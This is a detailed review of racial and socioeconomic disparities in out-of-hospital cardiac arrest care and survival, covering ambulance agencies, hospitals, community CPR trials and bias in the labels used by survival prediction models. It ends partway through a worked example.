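Most of the extra time in poor areas was time on the scene, which is hard to interpret. Under current guidelines, crews should resuscitate patients where they lie, so a longer stay can mean better care, but it can also mean that the crew had trouble getting the patient out of the building. The study also left out everyone who died at the scene, a large share of all patients.

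Response times barely differ by race, at least between agencies. In *Cardiac Arrest Survival at Emergency Medical Service Agencies in Catchment Areas*, Uzendu, Spertus and colleagues (2023) found that the median time from call to arrival was 9.6 minutes for agencies serving mostly Black and Hispanic areas and 9.7 minutes for agencies serving mostly White ones.

### Differences between ambulance agencies

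Survival to discharge ranged from 3.4% to 22.0% between counties in an analysis described in the CARES 2021 annual report. Black people made up nearly 21% of residents in the quarter of counties with the lowest survival and 6.2% in the quarter with the highest. Across 470 EMS agencies, the rate of favourable neurological survival, adjusted for the kind of patients each agency treats, ranged from 1.8% to 14.8%. The median was 12% in the best quarter of agencies and 6% in the worst. UT Southwestern's *EMS training on key skills improves heart attack survival* (2024) reports these agency figures, which are for cardiac arrest despite the title.

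Uzendu and colleagues asked whether ambulance agencies that serve mostly Black and Hispanic areas do worse. They used 258,342 adult arrests that CARES recorded from 2015 to 2019 and left out arrests that a crew witnessed. Of the 764 agencies, 82 worked in areas where more than half the residents were Black or Hispanic. They measured survival to hospital admission because an agency can affect that part of survival most.

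To compare agencies with different patients, the researchers calculated a risk-standardised survival rate for each agency. They adjusted for age, sex, the cause and place of the arrest, whether it was witnessed, bystander CPR, first heart rhythm and whether the area was urban. They divided the number of survivors the model predicted from the agency's own record by the number expected if an average agency had treated the same patients, then multiplied the result by the overall survival rate. If an agency has 93 predicted survivors and 100 expected survivors, and the overall survival rate is 27.5%, its risk-standardised rate is 0.93 × 27.5%, or 25.6%.

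The average rate of survival to hospital admission was 25.8% for agencies in mostly Black and Hispanic areas and 27.7% for agencies in mostly White areas. If that gap of 1.9 percentage points applied to every arrest, closing it would have meant about 1,400 more admissions among the 74,451 patients in the Black and Hispanic areas. Of the 82 agencies in those areas, 39% were in the lowest quarter for survival, but 12 (15%) were in the highest, so a low rate is not inevitable.

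The gap barely changed (25.9% and 27.7%) when the researchers adjusted for the agencies' own performance, measured by response times, how often crews stopped resuscitation at the scene, and how often police or firefighters gave CPR or applied a defibrillator. The registry has little other information about how agencies work, so a later team sent agencies a questionnaire in 2022 and 2023. *Resuscitation Practices at Emergency Medical Service Agencies* (2025) covers 470 agencies, 47 of them in mostly Black and Hispanic areas. The first three rows of the table come from the registry study and the rest from the questionnaire.

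| | Agencies in mostly Black and Hispanic areas | Agencies in mostly White areas |
|---|---|---|
| First responders began CPR when no bystander had | 54.4% | 54.5% |
| First responders were first to apply a defibrillator | 20.8% | 24.5% |
| Survived to admission (risk-standardised) | 25.8% | 27.7% |
| Dispatchers and police always recognise an arrest | 29.8% | 43.0% |
| Police respond to cardiac arrests | 46.8% | 68.9% |
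| Police start CPR | 59.6% | 83.2% |
| Police apply a defibrillator | 29.8% | 60.0% |
| Agency tests its staff's CPR skills every year | 46.5% | 65.0% |
| Crews use waveform capnography | 91.5% | 99.5% |

Waveform capnography tracks the carbon dioxide in a patient's breath, which helps a crew tell whether a breathing tube is in place and whether compressions are moving blood. The largest differences concern the police, who in many places reach the patient before the ambulance. Adjusting for these practices narrowed the survival gap but did not close it. The agencies described their own practices, years after the arrests. One group had only 47 agencies, so each agency changes that group's percentages by about two points.

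These comparisons could understate or overstate differences in care between agencies. The models adjust for bystander CPR and first rhythm, but a late or poorly organised response makes a flat line more likely, so the adjustment may hide some of an agency's shortcomings. The models also leave out race, and the registry does not systematically record other illnesses. If Black patients had worse odds with every agency because more of them were already ill, agencies with many Black patients would score lower even if their crews were just as good. Among patients with a recorded race, nearly two-thirds were Black or Hispanic in one group of agencies and about a fifth in the other. Comparing patients of different races within the same agency would help to settle this, but the study did not do that.

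The UT Southwestern account lists seven practices that were more common at agencies with high survival. Five concern training, such as running full simulations at least every six months. The other two are using devices that give feedback on compressions and taking patients to a specialised cardiac arrest centre. Agencies in the top quarter for survival were more likely to have adopted four or more of these practices than those in the bottom quarter. The link need not be causal, because a well-funded agency may both train more and perform better in other ways.

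### Moving the patient or stopping at the scene

When a patient's heart does not restart, the crew can continue resuscitation at the scene, drive to hospital while giving CPR, or stop. The quality of chest compressions tends to fall during a move, and earlier research linked moving patients during resuscitation to lower survival.

In *Disparities in Emergency Medical Services Intra-Arrest Transport by Neighborhood Socioeconomic Vulnerability*, Hewlett, Crowe and colleagues (2026) studied 61,524 arrests that 2,175 agencies treated in 2022. They ranked neighbourhoods by the Social Vulnerability Index, a federal score that combines 16 census measures, including some on poverty, language, housing and minority share. Crews left the scene before the heart had restarted in 41.1% of arrests in the most vulnerable quarter of neighbourhoods and 32.8% in the least vulnerable. After adjustment for the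 patient's age, sex and race, the heart rhythm, witnesses, bystander CPR and the type of place, the odds of this were 1.35 times as high in the most vulnerable quarter as in the least vulnerable (confidence interval 1.15 to 1.57). Applied to the 32.8% rate, that ratio gives about 40%, so adjustment removed little of the gap.

The patient's own race made no clear difference to whether crews moved them before the heart had restarted. Crews moved 40.2% of Black patients and 39.5% of White patients. The adjusted odds ratios, relative to White patients, were 1.08 for Black patients and 0.97 for Hispanic patients, both compatible with no difference. However, the index already includes a neighbourhood's minority share, so it may absorb some of the effect of race.

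Crews have told interviewers that they leave early when a scene is crowded, when they cannot communicate with the people there, or when they feel unsafe. Hewlett and colleagues suggest that these conditions are more common in vulnerable neighbourhoods. Local rules also matter, and 26% of 104 ambulance protocols from 43 states did not specify when to transport a patient. The statistical analysis accounted for similarities among patients treated by the same agency, but it did not separate agencies that always leave early from crews that leave early only in poor neighbourhoods. The higher rate of early transport may cause fewer deaths than the earlier research implies, because crews more often moved patients whose collapse somebody had witnessed or who had a shockable rhythm, and these patients have better chances of survival to begin with.

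Studies disagree about whether the time at which ambulance crews stop resuscitation differs by race. *Disparities in Emergency Medical Services Termination of Resuscitation Practices* (2025), one of the few direct comparisons within a single agency, followed 3,700 patients of a city fire department. Crews stopped resuscitation at the scene for 1,895 patients and recorded the time for 1,328 of them. They worked for an average of 25.8 minutes on White patients, 24.1 on Black patients and 23.7 on Hispanic patients, after adjustment for age, heart rhythm, whether the arrest was witnessed and bystander CPR. They took patients from all three groups to hospital at similar rates.

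A two-minute difference is small for a 25-minute resuscitation attempt, and it concerns only patients for whom the crew decided to stop. Crews may also stop sooner for a patient who has clearly been dead for some time, and the four adjustments capture that only in part. But unequal treatment would produce the same pattern, and differences between agencies can't explain the gap because one department treated all the patients.

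*The relationship between race and emergency medical services resuscitation intensity* (2024) uses data from a large trial of CPR methods, covering 5,370 patients whose hearts did not restart at the scene. Crews worked longer on Black patients than on White patients, but gave them fewer doses of adrenaline and were less likely to take them to hospital while resuscitation was still under way. Race was missing from 40% of the trial's records, so these results could change if those patients differ from the rest.

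Uzendu and colleagues found that agencies in mostly Black and Hispanic areas stopped resuscitation at the scene less often than agencies in mostly White areas. Among patients with no witness, no bystander CPR, no shockable rhythm and no return of a pulse, who together have less than a 1% chance of survival, the median rate of stopping was 12.6% in mostly Black and Hispanic areas and 15.8% in mostly White areas. Among patients who did not meet all four criteria, the rates were 11.3% and 22.9%. The evidence therefore does not support a general claim that crews give up sooner on Black patients. Stopping less often is not necessarily better care, since many of the additional patients taken to hospital will arrive with their hearts still stopped.

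### Which hospital patients reach

Ambulance crews do not always choose the hospital. Comilla Sasson, who led the 2012 neighbourhood study of bystander CPR, told Medical Xpress (2023) that some systems assign a hospital automatically at the time of the 911 call, some choose by distance or by the specialist care a patient needs, and others have a coordinator who spreads patients evenly across a region.

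Which hospital a patient is taken to seems to matter a great deal in Texas. Huebinger, Del Rios and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Receiving Hospital on Out‐of‐Hospital Cardiac Arrest Outcome*, studied 10,434 patients who survived to hospital admission between 2014 and 2021. They grouped patients by whether their neighbourhood was mostly White, Black or Hispanic, and divided hospitals into quarters by the share of patients who left with good brain function. That share was 37.1% in the best quarter and 11.3% in the worst. Compared with patients from White neighbourhoods, those from Black neighbourhoods had about a tenth of the odds of treatment at a higher-performing hospital, and those from Hispanic neighbourhoods had about a fifth.

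| Neighbourhood | Left hospital with good brain function | Adjusted odds ratio, ignoring the hospital | Adjusted odds ratio, hospital included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly White | 30.1% | 1 (reference) | 1 (reference) |
| Mostly Black | 15.4% | 0.5 (0.4–0.5) | 0.9 (0.7–1.05) |
| Mostly Hispanic | 19.2% | 0.6 (0.5–0.7) | 0.9 (0.8–0.99) |

For a patient with a 30.1% chance of a good outcome, an odds ratio of 0.5 lowers the chance to about 18%, while an odds ratio of 0.9 lowers it only to about 28%. Most of the gap among admitted patients therefore lies between hospitals. The gap within hospitals is small, and for Black neighbourhoods it could be zero.

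This does not prove that the hospitals cause the gap. The researchers ranked hospitals by the outcomes of the same patients they were studying, so a hospital whose patients arrive later or sicker can rank low even if its care is good. A random intercept for each hospital has the same weakness, because it absorbs any differences between hospitals' patients that the model doesn't adjust for. If nearly all the patients from a neighbourhood go to one hospital, no model can cleanly separate the effect of the hospital from the effect of living there. The odds ratios of 0.1 and 0.2 suggest that in Texas there is little overlap between the hospitals that serve different neighbourhoods.

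Huebinger's team studied the same question with national CARES data, and he told the Sudden Cardiac Arrest Foundation (2023) that the findings agreed with the Texas results. He sees hospital quality as an important target for reducing disparities. But the major limitation, Medical Xpress reports, is that the researchers do not know what differs between the hospitals.

### Angiography and temperature control

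Two treatments have received most of the attention. The first is coronary angiography, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries, together with percutaneous coronary intervention (PCI), which opens a blocked artery, usually with a stent. The second is temperature control, also called targeted temperature management, which means cooling an unconscious patient or preventing fever to limit brain damage.

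Hospitals differ in how often they perform prompt angiography, even when the case for it is strong. Some patients have an electrocardiogram pattern called STEMI, which usually means that an artery is completely blocked. Among 14,533 patients with this pattern and an out-of-hospital cardiac arrest, treated at 673 hospitals, 86.8% had angiography within two hours of arrival, 1,009 had it later and 906 never had it. The American College of Cardiology's *Substantial Hospital-Level Variation in Immediate Coronary Angiography* (2026) reports that the two-hour rate varied substantially between hospitals.

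*Race and ethnicity disparities in post-arrest care in Texas* (Huebinger, Chavez and colleagues, 2022) used registry data to compare 3,916 White, 2,251 Black and 2,196 Hispanic patients admitted between 2014 and 2020, grouped by their own recorded race. Before the model included the hospital, Black patients had 0.4 times the odds of PCI that White patients had. Hispanic patients had 0.6 times the odds of PCI and 0.8 times the odds of temperature control. Once the model included the hospital, most of these differences disappeared, and Black patients were more likely than White patients to get temperature control. Differences in need may also explain part of the original PCI gap, because PCI helps only if an artery is blocked, and the causes of arrest may differ between groups.

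Income follows the same pattern. *Socioeconomic status and post-arrest care after out-of-hospital cardiac arrest in Texas* (2022), a companion study of 9,936 patients, found that patients from the poorest quarter of neighbourhoods had lower odds of temperature control (odds ratio 0.5) and PCI (0.6) than patients from the richest quarter. Temperature control was also less common in neighbourhoods where fewer people had finished school or had jobs. None of these differences was statistically significant once the model included the hospital. In the university's account of the work, *Emergency Medicine research helps mitigate disparities in access to life-saving care*, Brown (2022) concludes that hospitals caring for poor patients may provide worse care after an arrest. However, a non-significant result does not establish that care was equal within hospitals, especially when few hospitals treat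 many patients from both rich and poor neighbourhoods.

The best evidence on temperature control comes from *Hispanic/Latino-Serving Hospitals Provide Less Targeted Temperature Management* (Morris, Mazzeffi and colleagues, 2021), a national study of 96,695 CARES patients admitted between 2013 and 2019. Hospitals gave temperature control to 45.0% of Black patients, 43.3% of White patients and 37.5% of Hispanic patients. But within the same hospital, Hispanic patients (odds ratio 1.09) and Black patients (1.15) had slightly higher odds of receiving it than White patients.

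A group can be more likely to get a treatment at every hospital and still be less likely to get it overall. Suppose one hospital cools 50% of its White patients and 52% of its Hispanic patients, and a second cools 30% and 32%. If 20% of White patients and 70% of Hispanic patients go to the second hospital, then 46% of all White patients and 38% of all Hispanic patients are cooled.

In the registry, the 10% of hospitals with the highest share of Hispanic patients treated 47% of all Hispanic patients and less than 8% of patients from other groups. Patients at these hospitals had 0.59 times the odds of receiving temperature control, after adjustment for patient and arrest characteristics and for hospital type and size. Major teaching hospitals treated 34.5% of Black patients, compared with 18.7% of White patients and 18.9% of Hispanic patients, and teaching hospitals used temperature control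 more.

A few hospitals had no programme for the treatment. This was the recorded reason for 4.0% of untreated Hispanic patients, 2.5% of untreated Black patients and 1.8% of untreated White patients, so it explains only a small part of the difference. Doctors use the treatment on patients who do not wake up, but the registry has no neurological examination from before treatment. Black and Hispanic patients may therefore have had slightly higher odds of receiving it within hospitals only because they arrived in a worse state.

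The effect of the gap in temperature control on survival is uncertain. Guidelines recommended cooling during the study years, but a later large trial, TTM2, found that cooling patients to 33°C did not improve outcomes compared with keeping them at normal temperature. Morris and colleagues treat low use as a possible sign of other shortfalls in care that the registry does not measure, which seems a safer reading than that low use directly caused deaths.

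### Brain-injury assessment and withdrawal of treatment

Doctors and families who withdraw life support because they expect no recovery can be wrong, and once it is withdrawn, nobody can check their prediction. Jonathan Elmer and colleagues at the University of Pittsburgh asked at least three experts to estimate the chance that each comatose patient at one medical centre would have recovered if treatment had continued. For most patients who died after withdrawal, the experts put the chance at 1% or more (HealthDay, 2025). A 1% chance is still very low, but some of those patients might have lived.

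There is little direct evidence on whether race affects decisions to withdraw life-sustaining treatment after an out-of-hospital arrest. The 2022 Texas study of race included early withdrawal among its outcomes, but its main findings did not include a racial difference in early withdrawal. For comparison, among 4,121 patients with severe head injury in 2022, the odds of withdrawal were 0.49 times as high for Black patients and 0.59 times as high for Hispanic patients as for White patients, according to *Racial and Ethnic Differences in Withdrawal of Life-Sustaining Treatment and Hospice Referral*.

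Patients with head injuries differ from people whose brains have gone without oxygen, so the result may not carry over. In both settings, though, families often must decide for an unconscious relative under great uncertainty. The records do not show whether Black and Hispanic families asked for more time or whether doctors were slower to raise the question with them.

If doctors also withdraw treatment less often from Black and Hispanic patients after out-of-hospital arrests, more of those patients should survive with severe disability. Figures from Uzendu and colleagues are consistent with that. Among patients who left hospital alive, about 66% had favourable brain function in mostly Black and Hispanic ambulance catchments, compared with 86% in mostly White ones. But longer waits for CPR, which damage the brain, would produce the same difference, and bystander CPR was less common in the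 Black and Hispanic catchments (33.0% against 41.6%). Withdrawal rates by race from the same hospitals would help to distinguish between the two explanations.

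## The survival gap, its causes, and what happened when care improved

In three urban counties of the San Francisco Bay Area, Black, Asian, Hispanic and Pacific Islander adults whose hearts stopped outside hospital were each about a fifth less likely than White adults to leave hospital alive. This estimate comes from 10,757 arrests recorded in the CARES registry between 2009 and 2021, and is adjusted for age, sex, the place of the arrest and its median income, whether anyone witnessed the collapse, bystander CPR and the first heart rhythm. The risk ratios for survival relative to White patients were 0.79 for Black and Hispanic patients and 0.78 for Asian and Pacific Islander patients. If 10% of White patients survived, just under 8% of otherwise similar patients in the other groups would. Survival with good brain function was also lower in all four groups.

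The four ratios are nearly identical, which suggests a shared cause, but the researchers found no variable that was associated with lower survival across the groups. The similarity may be partly due to chance. Pacific Islanders made up 6% of the patients, about 645 people, so their ratio is much less certain than the one for Black patients.

### How large the gap is

Estimates of the gap depend on what researchers adjust for. A meta-analysis of American studies, *Racial disparities, comorbidities, and low body mass index reduce survival*, put White patients' odds of surviving an out-of-hospital arrest at 2.17 times those of Black patients (confidence interval 1.60 to 2.94). At a White survival rate of 10.5%, that would mean about 5.1% of Black patients survive. The analysis pools raw counts, so its estimate includes the effects of differences in age, location, rhythm and CPR, which the Bay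 Area researchers adjusted for. The raw gap better reflects how many people die, while the adjusted gap shows how much the recorded factors leave unexplained.

There is less evidence on income. Rivera, Kumar and colleagues (2016) followed 320 people in South Florida and found that survival rose with neighbourhood income (*Disparities in Survival with Bystander CPR following Cardiopulmonary Arrest*). At the national survival rate, a group that size would include only about 30 survivors, too few to measure this increase well.

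In Houston, Black patients had worse neurological outcomes than White patients but did not have higher odds of dying in hospital. Monlezun, Samura and colleagues (2021), in *Racial and Socioeconomic Disparities in Out-Of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest Outcomes*, studied 3,952 adults who reached 38 hospitals between 2007 and the start of 2016. In hospital, 66.6% of White patients and 66.9% of the others died. After adjustment, Black patients had slightly lower odds of dying in hospital than White patients (odds ratio 0.84, interval 0.71 to 1.00). But their odds of a poor neurological outcome were 2.21 times as high (1.25 to 3.92), and those who survived were more likely to go to a nursing or long-term care facility than home. Hispanic patients did about as well as White patients.

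Monlezun and colleagues suspect that Black families more often ask doctors to continue life-prolonging treatment, which would fit the lower rate at which treatment is withdrawn from Black patients with head injuries. The neurological result is fragile. Judging from the counts and percentages, the researchers had a neurological score for only about 410 patients, of whom 72% had a poor outcome, compared with about a fifth of survivors nationally. Hospitals may have recorded scores mainly for patients who were doing badly, and if they did so differently for different groups, the odds ratio of 2.21 could be much too high or much too low.

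Black residents made up 42.6% of the Houston arrests and 22.8% of the population. Other American studies have consistently found that cardiac arrest is about twice as common among Black people as among White people. This difference affects the number of deaths more than the survival gap does. For example, if one population has 100 arrests and 10% survival, and another of the same size has 200 arrests and 8% survival, the first has 90 deaths and the second has 184. Raising survival in the second population to 10% would prevent 4 of the 94 extra deaths. The other 90 are due to the higher number of arrests.

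### What adjustment can show

Black patients are less likely to receive bystander CPR and less likely to be in a shockable rhythm when crews arrive. To estimate how much of the survival gap these two factors account for, researchers usually fit a model twice, once without the factors and once with them. If a gap of 3 percentage points shrinks to 1.5, they conclude that the factors account for half of it. This method is called mediation analysis, and the factors are called mediators because they are steps on the path from a patient's group to their outcome.

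Figures from Chicago allow a rough estimate of how much of the survival gap comes from differences in the first heart rhythm. *Measuring disparities in out of hospital cardiac arrest outcomes in Chicago* (2025) covers 13,778 arrests that the city's fire department treated from 2014 to 2021, grouped by the majority population of the community area. The first rhythm was shockable in 19.8% of arrests in White areas, 14.9% in Hispanic areas and 12.6% in Black areas. Nationally, 25.2% of patients with a shockable rhythm and 4.4% of the rest survive with good brain function. If those rates applied everywhere in Chicago, 8.5% of patients in White areas, 7.5% in Hispanic areas and 7.0% in Black areas would survive with good brain function, which puts Black areas 18% below White areas. The study reports a gap of more than 30% for both Black and Hispanic areas, so rhythm could explain roughly half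 of the gap for Black areas and less for Hispanic areas.

This calculation cannot prove that rhythm causes half the gap, because a shockable rhythm fades while the patient waits for help. In the Japanese data, the slowest ambulance crews found a shockable rhythm about half as often as the fastest, a larger difference than the one between Chicago's White and Black areas. Adjusting for rhythm therefore removes some of the effect of slow help and some of the effect of heart and kidney disease, and the two can't be told apart from the result.

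Bystander CPR has a different weakness as a mediator, since patients whose arrest is witnessed receive it more often and are more likely to survive even without it. Adjusting for whether the arrest was witnessed helps, but nobody knows how long an unwitnessed patient had been down. The two-model method also assumes that CPR benefits every group equally, but the national comparison of patients with and without bystander CPR found a much smaller benefit for Black patients.

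Odds ratios can also mislead, because they can change when a strong predictor is added to the model, even if that predictor is equally common in both groups. Suppose half of each group has a shockable rhythm, and that within each rhythm Black patients have half the odds of survival. If White survival is 50% with a shockable rhythm and 5% without, Black survival is 33% and 2.6%. The odds ratio across all patients is 0.58, and adjusting for rhythm changes it to 0.50, even though rhythm does not contribute to the gap. Risk ratios, which the Bay Area researchers used, avoid this problem. In their study, a gap of about a fifth remained after adjustment for both CPR and rhythm, so these two factors, as CARES records them, leave a good deal of the gap unexplained.

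### Ventura County, where survival was similar

Reinier, Sargsyan and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Sudden Cardiac Arrest by Race/Ethnicity Among Residents of Ventura County*, found no significant difference in survival between Hispanic, Asian and White patients in a Southern California county where more than 40% of residents are Hispanic. They identified every arrest in which ambulance crews attempted resuscitation over five years, and physicians reviewed the records to keep only those with a likely cardiac cause.

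| | Hispanic (381) | Asian (86) | White (1,022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean age | 67.0 | 73.6 | 72.6 |
| Diabetes* | 58.9% | 57.8% | 35.7% |
| Chronic kidney disease* | 40.7% | 51.6% | 29.0% |
| Bystander CPR | 51.4% | 62.8% | 55.1% |
| Mean response time, minutes | 6.0 | 6.4 | 6.2 |
| Shockable first rhythm | 23.9% | 11.6% | 26.2% |
| Survived to discharge | 13.9% | 11.8% | 13.0% |

*Among adults whose earlier medical records the researchers obtained, between 74% and 79% of each group.

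Hispanic patients were sicker than White patients before their arrests, and 72% of them lived in census tracts with below-median income, compared with 46% of White patients. They still got help about as fast and received bystander CPR nearly as often. These findings alone don't show that equal care produces equal survival even when health and income differ.

The numbers are too small to support that conclusion. Hispanic patients were also more than five years younger on average, which should have improved their survival. After adjustment for age, their odds of survival were 0.8 times those of White patients, with an interval from 0.5 to 1.1. For a White patient with a 13.0% chance of survival, a ratio of 0.8 corresponds to about 10.7% for a Hispanic patient of the same age, a gap close to the one in the Bay Area. The Ventura County data are therefore compatible with both no gap and the Bay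 Area's gap. Only 10 Asian patients survived, so the estimate for them is even less precise. Reinier and colleagues left Black patients out of the comparison because there were only 31.

Asian patients received bystander CPR more often than any other group, and ambulances reached them about as quickly, yet crews found a shockable rhythm less than half as often as in White patients. Slow help is an unlikely explanation, unless the delay came before the 911 call. The Asian patients' high rates of diabetes and kidney disease are a more plausible one, but with 86 patients this is still a guess.

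### North Carolina

In 2010 North Carolina began HeartRescue, a statewide programme that trained hospital staff and first responders and taught the public to do CPR and use defibrillators. Møller, Hansen and colleagues used CARES data from 16 counties to check whether both Black and White patients had benefited (*Race Differences in Interventions and Survival After Out of Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, 2021). Merschel gives the results for more than 7,000 arrests, about 37% of them in Black adults, in *Cardiac arrest program may improve bystander CPR but not survival*.

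| | 2010 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Bystander CPR, Black patients | 37% | 46% |
| Bystander CPR, White patients | 39% | 52% |
| Survived to discharge, Black patients | about 9% | about 9% |
| Survived to discharge, White patients | 8% | 11.4% |

When the programme began, survival was no lower among Black patients than among White patients. A gap opened during the programme, as survival rose among White patients and stayed the same among Black patients. First responders also used defibrillators more often on White patients by the end than at the start. Their use on Black patients rose too, but that increase could be due to chance.

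The result is less clear-cut than the headline, because a comparison of the first and last years could have missed a gain among Black patients as large as the 3.4-point gain among White patients. If the arrests were spread evenly over the five years, there were about 520 Black patients a year, and chance alone could move the difference between two years' survival rates by up to 3.5 points.

If bystander CPR adds 2.4 percentage points to a White patient's chance of survival, as the national odds ratio implied, then giving it to 13 more White patients in every 100 would raise White survival by about 0.3 points, less than a tenth of the actual rise. Something else must have produced most of the gain, perhaps earlier shocks, better hospital care or a change in which patients had arrests.

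One explanation Møller and colleagues give is that Black patients less often had a shockable heart rhythm when first responders arrived. These patients were also more often alone when they collapsed. Ambulances took eight minutes on average to reach both groups, but the researchers did not measure the response times of police and firefighters, who would have brought a defibrillator sooner. Marina Del Rios, an emergency physician who was not involved in the research, told Merschel that the findings raise questions about hospitals.

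### The randomised trials

HeartRescue had no comparison group, so nobody knows what would have happened without it. According to Duke Health, an earlier analysis of 4,961 arrests in 11 of the state's counties found that survival had increased only among patients who received bystander CPR. That increase could reflect a change in which patients received bystander CPR, so it is weaker evidence for teaching CPR than it first appeared.

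*RAndomized Cluster Evaluation of Cardiac ARrest Systems (RACE-CARS) trial* describes a later and much better test in the same state, a seven-year trial that randomised 62 counties, grouped into 57 clusters, to a package of community measures or to usual care. Randomising whole counties makes sense because a 911 centre or a training campaign serves everyone in its area. The package included faster recognition of arrests by 911 call-takers, systematic CPR coaching by telephone and earlier defibrillation by first responders. The investigators assumed that effective care for cardiac arrest is already known but that the systems to deliver it are lacking. About 8 million of the state's 10 million people live in these counties, and the goal was to raise survival with favourable neurological function from about 9% to 12% (CARES).

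The programme did not increase survival, as Pkhakadze (2026), in *Community CPR and EMS intervention program did not increase survival*, reported in November 2026.

The target was ambitious. In the 2025 national data, favourable neurological survival was 5 percentage points higher with bystander CPR than without it. Even if CPR caused that whole difference, the CPR rate would have to rise by 60 points to lift overall survival by 3. Bystander defibrillation can help each patient more, but very few receive it. Excluding nursing homes and healthcare facilities, bystanders applied a defibrillator in 2.5% of arrests in 2025, and 30.8% of those patients survived with good brain function (CARES). If twice as many patients received bystander defibrillation, and survival among the additional patients rose from the average of 8.3% to 30.8%, overall survival would rise by less than 0.6 points. Even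 that estimate is generous, because most patients who receive bystander defibrillation collapsed in public, where survival is higher anyway.

A trial like this can also miss a real but modest benefit. Usual care in the control counties may have improved too, especially since the state had been running public CPR campaigns since 2010, and that would shrink the difference between the two arms. An average over 62 counties could also hide a benefit for one racial group and none for another. After HeartRescue, the results by race matter at least as much as the overall result.

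The same pattern appeared in August 2026 in HeartRunner, a trial of sending trained community volunteers to nearby cardiac arrests. The European Society of Cardiology (2026) reported that bystander CPR and defibrillation both increased, but 30-day survival did not improve significantly. Volunteers add less where professionals arrive within minutes, and the society called for further studies in regions where ambulances are slower.

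### Chicago

In 2020 Illinois Heart Rescue, a non-profit, began reviewing 911 recordings with Chicago's emergency call centre and training call-takers to recognise cardiac arrests and coach callers.

| | 2020 | 2024 | American Heart Association standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call-taker recognised the need for CPR | 48.6% | 65.1% | 75% |
| Call-taker began CPR instructions | 36.8% | 48.8% | – |
| Caller began compressions | 35.1% | 47.8% | – |
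| Call received to first compression, seconds | 133 | 116 | 150 (90 for the best teams) |

Illinois Heart Rescue's *OEMC T-CPR Report* (2025) credits the programme with racial parity in bystander CPR and a 19.3% increase in overall survival between 2021 and 2023. Call handling, which the training was meant to change, showed large and steady gains. The survival claim is weaker. The increase has to be relative, since only about one patient in ten survives, and a rise from, say, 10% to 11.9% is about the most that chance could produce between two years with some 1,700 arrests each. The baseline year, 2021, also fell in the pandemic, so some recovery might have happened without the programme. Telephone coaching also has limits. Among 387 cases where something prevented it, 24.5% of callers could not move the patient, 22.7% refused and 20.2% were not with the patient.

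The 2025 study by community area ends in 2021, so most of its arrests predate this work. Bystander CPR and defibrillator use were lowest in Black areas. Bystander CPR was associated with higher odds of favourable neurological survival in White areas (odds ratio 1.40) and integrated areas (2.02), but there was no significant association in Black or Hispanic areas. This matches the national finding, but within one city and one ambulance service, so differences between ambulance agencies cannot explain it.

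The pattern for defibrillators was almost the reverse. Their use before the ambulance came predicted favourable survival in Black, Hispanic and integrated areas, but not in White ones. A significant result in one type of area and a non-significant one in another do not by themselves show that the areas differ, and few patients anywhere got a shock from a bystander. Still, if the hearts of patients in Black and Hispanic areas could not be saved, early defibrillation should not have helped them either. A defibrillator delivers much the same shock whoever uses it, but the quality of chest compressions varies and is not recorded.

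Women in the study were more likely than men to reach a hospital ward alive in every kind of area, but they had better neurological survival only in White and integrated areas. Elsewhere, they probably lost their advantage after admission or because of brain injury that occurred before the heart restarted. The Texas findings on which hospitals patients reach make hospital care a plausible cause.

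### Causes nobody has measured well

Recorded differences in CPR, heart rhythm and response time explain only part of the survival gap, and *Rurality and Area Deprivation and Outcomes After Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* notes that patient characteristics and ambulance treatment do not fully explain the differences between regions either. The leading candidates for the rest are the delay between collapse and the 911 call, the quality of compressions, illness before the arrest, and hospital care in the following days, all of which registries record poorly. Raising CPR rates would do little to change any of these, which may explain why some programmes have raised CPR rates without raising survival.

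Comparing the racial survival gap in arrests witnessed by 911 responders with the gap in other arrests could separate some of these causes, and the data already exist. In 2025, 12.6% of arrests in CARES, 17,627 people, happened in front of a 911 responder, and 18.1% of those patients survived. Their care starts at once, so a slow call or a hesitant bystander cannot have harmed them during the arrest itself. If the gap nearly vanished among these patients, the minutes lost before help arrives would be the most likely cause of the gap elsewhere. If it stayed as wide, researchers should look instead at patients' health before the arrest, the crews and the hospitals. These patients are not a random sample, since most had called for help before their hearts stopped, and groups may differ in how soon they call.

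## How unequal care enters outcome labels and predictors

Registries record a death the same way whether the patient's heart was beyond saving or help came too late. Researchers who build survival models use that record as the outcome label, so the label and the models' predictions reflect both the patient's condition and the care the patient received.

### What a survival label records

Suppose that bystander CPR is the only care that varies, and take all patients in the same condition x, meaning the same age, illnesses and cause of arrest. Their survival rate is:

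p(x) = c(x) · s₁(x) + (1 − c(x)) · s₀(x)

Here c(x) is the share of these patients who receive CPR, s₁(x) is their survival rate with it and s₀(x) is their survival rate without it. A model that predicts survival from x alone estimates p(x). More data make that estimate more precise but can't separate it into c, s₁ and s₀. If c is lower in one group, p is lower there too, even when patients in both groups would benefit equally from CPR.

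van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, use a general form of this equation, in which c is the treatment policy that clinicians followed when the data were gathered. They point out that an accurate model will predict worse outcomes for patients who historically got worse care than for similar patients who got better care. High accuracy therefore doesn't rule out the problem.

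Care has many steps, and each has its own c. If a registry records a step, a model can use it as a predictor and estimate survival with and without it. The effects of unrecorded steps remain mixed into s₁ and s₀. *Self-fulfilling prophecies and machine learning in resuscitation science* (2023), a review of the problem in this field, states that many of the clinical actions that affect a patient's outcome are missing from the data.

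### Two groups with the same illness

In a hypothetical example, 1,000 White patients and 1,000 Black or Hispanic patients are identical in age and health. Bystanders give CPR to 47.4% of the White patients and 38.5% of the Black or Hispanic patients, which are the real CARES rates for witnessed arrests at home. The survival rates, 14% with CPR and 7% without it, are invented.

With these numbers, 10.3% of the White patients and 9.7% of the Black or Hispanic patients survive. A race-blind model, which leaves out patients' recorded race, can use CPR as a predictor and give everyone the correct chance of survival, 14% with CPR or 7% without. It is perfectly calibrated in both groups. But if a crew treated any prediction below 10% as a poor prospect, 615 of the Black or Hispanic patients would be classed that way, compared with 526 of the White patients, though the two groups were equally healthy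 before they collapsed.

Now suppose that the Black or Hispanic patients also get poorer care that nobody records, such as weaker compressions or a worse hospital, and that this cuts their survival after CPR from 14% to 11%. Among patients who received CPR, 66 of 474 White patients and 42 of 385 Black or Hispanic patients survive. Their combined survival rate is 12.7%, and a race-blind model predicts that rate for every patient who received CPR.

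| | White patients | Black or Hispanic patients |
|---|---|---|
| Received bystander CPR | 474 | 385 |
| Predicted survival after CPR | 12.7% | 12.7% |
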